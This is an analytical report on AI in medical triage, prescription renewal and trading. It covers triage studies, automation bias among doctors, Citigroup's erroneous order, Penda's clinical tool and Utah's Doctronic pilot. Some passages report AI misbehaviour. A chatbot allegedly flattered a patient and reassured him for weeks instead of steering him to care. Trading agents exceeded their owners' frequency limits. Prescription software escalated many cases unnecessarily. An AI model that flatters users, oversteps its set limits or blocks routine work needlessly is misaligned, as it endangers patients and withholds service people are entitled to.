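Users had little to help them tell good advice from bad. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their own confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 responses that under-triaged an emergency. A chatbot that sounds equally sure whether or not it is right gives its user no reason to get a second opinion.

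The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so much of the error in judging urgency was there before any user became involved. People using the models were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, so the models made their decisions neither measurably better nor worse. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was.

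Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. That should help with judgement and perhaps with asking questions, but it is less clear that it would help users choose from a list. The researchers also found that a model's high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using it. Tests in which a language model played the patient didn't predict this well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users. Even the real participants had an easier task than most patients, since they had a written description of their symptoms and weren't in pain.

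### A chatbot in a clinic

A system designed to conduct interviews produced a more favourable result. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE on 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Many of the researchers work for Google. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the clinician could read the conversation before the visit.

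AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses what is missing to choose its next question. Before offering a diagnosis, it summarises the information it has gathered and asks the patient to correct it. This addresses two of the problems in the earlier trial, since the patient doesn't have to guess which symptoms matter and the system doesn't answer after one message.

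The final diagnosis, which doctors established from the patient's records eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. The patients never saw AMIE's plans. Doctors who didn't know where each plan came from rated AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

The study is weaker evidence on urgency, because clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care and the researchers excluded mental health complaints. A physician watched every chat, ready to stop it if it became dangerous, but never had to. Even if one chat in 33 needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such chats in 100.

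The physicians spoke up three times, and two of those remarks concerned urgency. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In the other, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Neither patient was in danger, but when someone uses a chatbot at home, no physician is listening who could ask a question the chatbot missed.

Two more patients had to leave the study during the chat because they really wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although their appointments were for something else. Clinic staff had already spoken to these patients or read their requests, but these concerns emerged only during the chat.

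### What a person would have done

No triage service catches everything, so a chatbot's error rate should be compared with a human one. The fairest comparison is with a nurse on a telephone advice line, who also can't examine the patient and relies on what the caller says. The nurse, however, can hear a caller gasping between words and can keep asking until the answer is clear. A nurse in an emergency department has more information, but *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that even trained nurses there may misclassify a substantial minority of patients.

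*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* partly compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the NHS 111 website, an official British service that takes patients through fixed questions. Both chatbots sent all five emergency vignettes to the emergency department, while the website sent four. For the fifth, acute glaucoma, which can destroy sight within hours or days, the website recommended a call with a nurse. The nurse might well have sent the patient to the emergency department, and the chatbots don't offer this second check. Both chatbots rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. Five emergencies are too few to rank the services, but they do show that a chatbot can match an official alternative on classic cases.

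A high overall score can be misleading when the test contains many emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models on 50 vignettes. Half of the patients needed emergency care, so a program that always answered "go to hospital" would have scored 50%. Emergencies are surely much rarer among people who ask a chatbot about a symptom at home, so the same program would be nearly useless to them.

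### Reassurance over months

The ChatGPT Health test measured one answer at a time, whereas a lawsuit filed in July 2026 concerns a conversation that allegedly went on for months. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives the account of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida who used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since retired. No court has tested his allegations, described below, and the complaint quotes only selected messages.

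Winters began asking ChatGPT general questions in June 2024. In October he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT told him when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. According to the complaint, such reminders became rarer as he used the chatbot more, and its replies became personal treatment plans. An update in April 2025 let ChatGPT draw more heavily on past conversations.

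In June 2025 he had two attacks of dizziness, the second while he was preaching. Paramedics examined him and said his condition appeared stable. ChatGPT then allegedly told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. On June 10 he was too dizzy to stand and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph showing the distance back to his chair, and it explained how to move across the floor. When he said people at church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

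Hours before his collapse, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was "not something dangerous". On July 13 he called an ambulance, and doctors found large blood clots in both lungs. They attributed the clots to his lack of movement and doubted he had dysautonomia. They also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, some clots may have formed before he spent weeks in the recliner, which would complicate the claim that ChatGPT's advice caused them. It would also mean that a hospital might have found them in June.

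An OpenAI spokesman said that the chatbot isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment and that the company takes health-related safety seriously, according to Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*.

The paramedics also failed to find anything seriously wrong, but they saw Winters only once. Telling a dizzy man to rest for an evening can be reasonable. Repeating that advice for five weeks can be dangerous even if no single reply looks outrageous, because by then the symptoms have persisted and sitting still has itself become a risk.

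If a chatbot remembers its first diagnosis, it may interpret each new symptom as part of it, which would make its fifth answer little safer than its first. If its errors were instead independent, and it had a 50% chance of missing an emergency each time the patient asked, the chance of missing it five times in a row would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. By Winters's account, the chatbot interpreted dizziness as a "crash" in a recovery plan and a tender groin as part of an old gut problem. A patient who trusts the plan may also stop listening to people who could correct it, such as Winters's wife, who is a nurse.

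Ramaswamy and colleagues opened a new conversation for every response so that one answer couldn't influence the next. This makes sense for comparing variants of a vignette, but it means this kind of failure can't occur in the test. *CARE-Bench* comes closer to testing for it by releasing a patient's facts in stages, so that testers can see whether the advice changes as the case looks more serious. However, its script fixes the patient's symptoms in advance, whereas a real patient's next symptom may depend on whether he followed the previous advice.

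## What human review catches and what it misses

In the Boston clinic, a physician watched every chat between AMIE and a patient and could have stopped any of them. Coinbase customers can similarly stop an order when they see its confirmation card. The benefit of such a check depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer overturns a correct decision.

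Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors but also overturns 1% of the correct decisions. Of the 500 errors, 200 get through. The reviewer also spoils 95 of the 9,500 correct decisions, so 295 of the final decisions are wrong, or about 3%. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns, then

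remaining error = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

The same reviewer would make a more accurate system worse. If the AI gets only 0.5% of decisions wrong, the reviewer corrects 30 of its 50 errors but overturns about 100 correct decisions, so wrong decisions rise from 50 to about 120. Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above *w* / (*c* + *w*), which is about 1.6% here.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Since a missed emergency usually does far more harm than a false alarm, review can be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors, provided it replaces dangerous errors with minor ones.

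The same reviewer may catch more or fewer errors depending on what they see first, how much they trust the system, and whether they have another way to find the right answer.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

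| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, which was well below 60% even for the best group. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the formula gives a final error rate of about 38% for the inexperienced radiologists and 29% for the very experienced. The inexperienced group would have had a lower error rate, 30%, if they had copied every suggestion.

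A hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, and radiologists might soon stop trusting it. The experiment is better evidence that trust lowers the catch rate than of what the rate is in an ordinary clinic.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans. Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of one set of scans as unremarkable. When the software falsely marked an aneurysm on those scans, the share fell to 23.3%. The very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so this is thin evidence that experts are immune. Rejecting a false mark may also be easier than finding a tumour the software has missed, because the mark shows the reader where to look.

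Doctors have accepted wrong machine readings outside the laboratory too. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They caught a far larger share of errors than the radiologists did, perhaps because they could read the tracing themselves and had not been shown a series of correct answers arranged to win their trust.

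### Doctors and language models

Language models explain their answers fluently, which could make a wrong one harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

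Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases. These averages understate the effect of the errors because only three of the second group's six cases contained one. If the second group did as well as the first on the three error-free cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the flawed ones.

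That is close to the 60% in the example above, but it probably overstates how well the doctors reviewed the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors avoided the bad advice because they never opened it.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below its unaided level, while correct advice raised it substantially.

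Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, according to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, but most of that advantage was lost when doctors used the model and gave the final answer themselves.

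Doctors followed the model too much in one trial and too little in the other. Both results make sense if doctors can't easily tell which of the model's answers are good. If so, doctors told to trust AI less would catch more errors but also reject more correct advice, and telling them to trust it more would do the reverse.

### Rare errors and short reviews

Researchers put errors into 30% to 50% of the cases in these experiments to have enough to measure. In practice, errors may be much rarer. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong and a doctor reviews 50 a day, she will see an error about once every 20 working days. On the other 19 days she is right to accept every decision, so she learns to trust the system and gets almost no practice at catching its errors.

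Reviewers may also have far less time than the doctors in Pakistan, who had about 12 minutes per case. A person who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, including the time to open the file.

For both reasons, the catch rate in routine work could be lower than in the experiments. It could also be higher, because doctors probably take more care over a real patient than over a written case.

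### Citigroup's order of May 2, 2022

A person, not an AI system, made the original error in Citigroup's London trading arm. But the trader then had to check an order on a screen before releasing it, as a customer does when an AI agent asks for approval. Two British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million and described the incident in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

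The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. An AI agent makes the same kind of error when it enters a dollar amount as a number of shares.

The trader did check the size, but looked at only one field, although others on the screen displayed the true value. The field the trader checked should have displayed the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed the trader's own entry with a minus sign, −58,000,000. The trader expected that number for a $58 million sale.

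At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader can. One soft block should have displayed the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. A final confirmation then displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

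The FCA traced what became of the basket:

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold on European exchanges | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

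Automatic controls and system rejections stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but $1.4 billion of sales still went through, 24 times what the trader had intended. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The loss would have been far larger if the trading algorithm hadn't spread the orders over the day.

The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. That desk was busy with clients asking why the market had dropped. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

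If three monitors each catch 60% of errors independently, all three miss only 6.4% of them. Citigroup's layers of monitoring were not independent, because the same holiday, missing data and flood of alerts weakened several of them at once. The trader found the error at 9:07 on a separate risk screen, which showed a position of −$800 million and falling when the trader expected about +$1.1 billion. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three minutes.

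A limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but London had none until 11 days after the error. Another control suspended trading in a share after a large price move. Its threshold had been raised from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

### When the software checks the clinician

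People who see too many warnings start to ignore them, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had to solve it before its tool, AI Consult, was usable. The tool reverses the usual arrangement by having AI check clinicians' work. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see the patient and type their notes. GPT-4o reads the notes in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal and must open and acknowledge a red one, but makes the final decision in every case.

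*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the design changed. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. The company then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes.

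In testing, acknowledging a red alert could make the tool check a half-written section and raise another red alert. The engineers removed that loop. They also stopped the tool from raising red alerts over every gap in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to satisfy them. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert.

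Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had the AI tool with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. That was about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that reviewers found such an error in roughly a third of visits without the tool. When errors are this common, even a 16% reduction can do a lot of good.

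The reviewers judged the visits from the notes, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write better notes, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, both of which had an interest in a good result. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

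A later randomised trial at Penda tested directly whether the tool helped patients. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, according to ReachMD, a medical news service. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

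The trial had so few treatment failures that it could detect only a large effect. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference of 0.2 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points either way, and the margin is wider after accounting for the grouping of patients by clinician. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement in this setting.

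Individual catches can still matter a great deal. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if the tool hadn't flagged her assessment. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a few cases like this would barely change the average outcome.

In this arrangement, the clinician examines the patient and forms an opinion before seeing the software's. The software therefore can't anchor that first judgement, as it could if a doctor were asked to approve an AI's diagnosis. But clinicians must still decide whether each red alert is right, and automation bias can affect that decision.

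### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the task without the machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight growths in the bowel. The software was on for some days and off for others. In examinations without it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

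The fall may have had other causes, because the study was observational and the patients in the two periods differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find, and that it is unclear how patients came to be in the later group. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

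Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues called it hypothesis-generating. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors redirect their attention when software takes over part of a task, and that this is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

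A Norwegian trial later tested the idea more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it, but had no clear gain or loss afterwards.

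Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times those before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the Polish study's own interval extends to 0.89. The Norwegian measure, unlike the Polish one, also leaves out small polyps, which a less attentive doctor may be more likely to miss. On balance, a rapid loss of skill now looks less likely than it did in 2025. Neither study can show what happens to doctors who use AI for ten years, or to trainees who never learn to work without it.

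### What makes a review effective

A reviewer needs the authority to stop a decision and a control that works quickly. Knight's engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty router, and Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel. These cases show that weak authority can be expensive, but we can't tell from them how much strengthening it would help. Where a firm can define an unacceptable order in advance, a hard block is better than a warning because a warning works only if someone reads it.

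According to the medical education review, the harder AI output is to check, the more people defer to it. A doctor who reads only a chatbot's summary of a patient can't notice a symptom that the summary leaves out. Similarly, a customer who sees "buy 400" needs the total cost in dollars to spot an order that is 20 times too large.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested one way to provide that evidence. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The doctors shown this information scored 7.6 percentage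 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case ratings. The ratings probably mattered more, because a doctor needs to know which answers to doubt, and a general accuracy figure is the same for every case. But the lights can warn of an error only if the other models detect it. If all three make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which may be worse than no light.

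General warnings and explanations have worked less well in tests. In chest X-ray research cited by *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable. The review of medical education found that explanations of an AI's reasoning don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Training is not a complete remedy either, since the doctors in Pakistan had received 20 hours of it.

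Reviewers need enough time, but the Pakistani trial gave everyone the same 75 minutes, so it can't show how quickly the catch rate falls as time runs short. A firm can at least calculate how many minutes reviewers will have per decision before it promises human review. Otherwise it may end up with a reviewer who has 29 seconds per case and takes the blame for the errors they miss.

Feedback lets reviewers learn from what they missed. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first output was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the problems it flagged. Penda was also coaching staff to use the tool during that time, which may explain part of the drop.

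Finally, an organisation can plant known errors in the reviewer's queue, such as a wrong prescription among those a physician checks in Utah, and intercept any the reviewer misses before they reach a patient or a market. The trials used planted errors to measure how doctors respond to bad advice, but did not test whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert. With enough planted errors, the organisation could at least measure the catch rate instead of assuming it. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

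## What replaces approval when an agent acts alone

When an agent acts without sign-off, no reviewer checks its orders for errors. Its owner instead has to limit the agent's actions in advance, then find and undo bad ones afterwards.

### Limits and instructions

Suppose a customer doesn't want her trading agent to lose more than $2,000. She can write that limit in its instructions, but this works only if the model follows them and calculates its losses correctly. She can instead put $2,000 in a separate account and give the agent access to nothing else. The limit then doesn't depend on the model, because the broker rejects any order the account can't pay for.

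The difference between asking an agent to stay within a limit and enforcing that limit matters because agents do exceed their instructions. In DX Research Group's second fleet of crypto agents, many traded far more often than their owners' frequency setting allowed, because the setting worked only as a request. If the platform had counted trades and rejected any above the limit, the owner's written strategy could not have overridden it.

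An outside limit still has to apply to the right quantity. A cap of $100 per order lets an agent that buys once a minute spend $39,000 in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. A $2,000 balance prevents that, but the agent can still sell what it bought and reuse the money. If each round trip costs 0.5% in fees and price gaps, 40 of them use up about 18% of the money.

The balance caps the loss only if the agent can't borrow or sell short. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the agent that kept selling shares it no longer owned built up an exposure of almost 6.5 times its capital. The customer therefore needs to limit the agent's permissions as well as keep the balance small. The customer might let the agent buy listed shares and sell the ones it holds, but not borrow, sell short or withdraw money.

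Blocking withdrawals is probably the least disruptive of these restrictions, since an agent that only trades has no reason to send money to strangers. Lobstar Wilde could give away its tokens because its wallet allowed withdrawals. The recipient needed only about 15 minutes to sell everything, so even an hour's delay on large transfers might have saved the tokens. Delaying every trade would be more disruptive, although an agent that takes four minutes to decide isn't relying on speed.

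Switching off an agent may leave its open orders in place, as can happen under Robinhood's terms for its employee testers. A better shutdown would also cancel those orders and withdraw the agent's access to the account. Somebody would then have to decide whether to keep what the agent had bought. Notifications and logs help that person work out what happened, but they don't limit the loss.

These limits keep the worst possible loss affordable, but they don't ensure that a purchase is sensible. An agent with $2,000 and no power to borrow can still put all the money into one obscure mining share.

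### What Doctronic's software may renew

Utah limited the drugs and decisions that Doctronic's software could handle, since the harm from a wrong prescription, unlike a trading loss, can't be capped by putting less money in an account. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

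The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of about 190 common medicines. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The company also excluded all injectable drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The list still covers drugs of widely varying risk, from vitamins and allergy tablets to blood thinners and antidepressants. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot excluded pain management drugs, but the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib. The state later removed two drugs, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* names as butalbital and flecainide. Butalbital, a sedative found in some headache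 pills, is habit-forming, although the programme was meant to focus on drugs with low abuse potential. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them.

A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and checks a pharmacy database, Surescripts, for a more recent prescription. If the dose there differs, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise, the software asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent laboratory tests. It then approves the renewal or escalates the case.

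The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician before handing over the drug. This gives the pilot a safeguard that a trading agent usually lacks, since a licensed person handles the order before it takes effect. But a pharmacist who sees a familiar drug at its usual dose may have no reason to question the renewal.

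### Rules that depend on a judgement

Some of these checks are much firmer than others. A drug is either on the list or not, however persuasive the patient is. A question about side effects is useful only if the patient answers accurately and the model understands the answer.

Legion Health, which runs another refill pilot in Utah, has rules that combine the two. Its software must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The hand-over is automatic once the software detects one of these, but detection may take judgement, and if the model misses a patient's hint about suicide, the hint won't trigger the rule.

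Outside testers who tried to break Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in a status report about three months after launch, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops blocked controlled substances. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a typical user can still forget to mention a symptom, which can cause a bad renewal without any attack.

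Some information may be missing even when the patient is honest. For example, a man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure needs occasional blood tests because the drug can raise potassium to dangerous levels. If the software asks whether he has had his test, he may truthfully answer yes without knowing that the result was abnormal. His answer would sound reassuring, but his medical record would show the problem.

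In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this gap and examined whether to make access to a patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board list improved record and continuity-of-care requirements among the changes to the pilot.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected more broadly that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic had claimed in its proposal, months before the board objected, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any interaction with the patient. If so, the software may ask many patients more questions than they get now. But an expired prescription gives a doctor a reason to call the patient in, and a quick online renewal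 removes that reason. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

### The first five months

In the first phase, a physician reads every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

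The software recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician approved 66 of those and questioned 6, and the second physician also questioned about 2 of the 6. Without the first review, all 72 would have gone to the pharmacy.

The 97% agreement rate is too high because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. If another physician had also read the 66 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, about 6 more would have been in doubt.

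Both percentages also measure agreement about the information the software gathered. A physician reading the lisinopril patient's answers would see the same reassuring "yes" and probably approve. The American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly argues in a letter about the pilot that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

But a disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements reported in the first three months as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. According to the state's slides, physicians also agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. This is partly reassuring about the software, but it also means that a single physician is an inconsistent check, so whether a patient gets a renewal may depend on who reads the case.

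The software was also often too cautious. It escalated the other 28% of cases, and the physicians considered 31% of the clinical escalations unnecessary. An unnecessary escalation takes up a doctor's time, and a patient who gives up waiting may stop taking a drug they need. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Reducing needless escalations would probably lead to more bad approvals, a tradeoff similar to setting the threshold on a sepsis score.

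The precision of the 91% figure depends on the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and reports only percentages. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95% with 100 recommended renewals, and from about 89% to 93% with 1,000. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the reviews, and a larger sample wouldn't remove any bias in their judgement.

Utah set a clearer standard for Nolla, the acne app. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. Nolla can apply to move on only if physicians agree with the software at least 95% of the time and it never misses a hard stop. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists how often physicians agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% threshold with 91% and meet it with 97%, so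 the result could depend on how the state counts second opinions.

### What 250 clean cases can show

The original agreement required physicians to review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients. The state has since required Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, and it must approve each move to the next phase. Becker's Hospital Review had already reported a separate count for each group in January, but the signed agreement had only the overall total.

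Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because 250 cases might simply not include one. If each renewal has probability *p* of a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

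A clean record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a serious error rate above about 1.2%, or one renewal in 84. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives approximately the same limit. The true rate may be far lower, but at 1.2% the software would make about 120 serious errors in its next 10,000 renewals.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
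|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row matters because a group can contain many drugs. The agreement lists more than 35 medicines in its cardiovascular category. If the state's groups follow those categories, 250 renewals would average about seven per drug. But common cholesterol and blood pressure pills would probably make up most of the renewals, leaving some drugs with none. The software may make similar errors on related drugs, in which case the group's record is informative about each of them. It is much less informative about a drug with its own dangers, such as flecainide, which the state later removed.

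The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, finding no serious errors in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Even a careful reviewer could find it nearly impossible to catch an error that only the patient's missing medical record would reveal.

Changes to the software also weaken the evidence. If Doctronic collects 250 clean cases and then tunes the system to approve more patients, those cases reflect only the older, more cautious version. That version would have sent the newly approved patients to a doctor, so the old cases provide little evidence about them. A sensible rule would restart at least part of the count after any change that makes approval easier.

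### From review to spot checks

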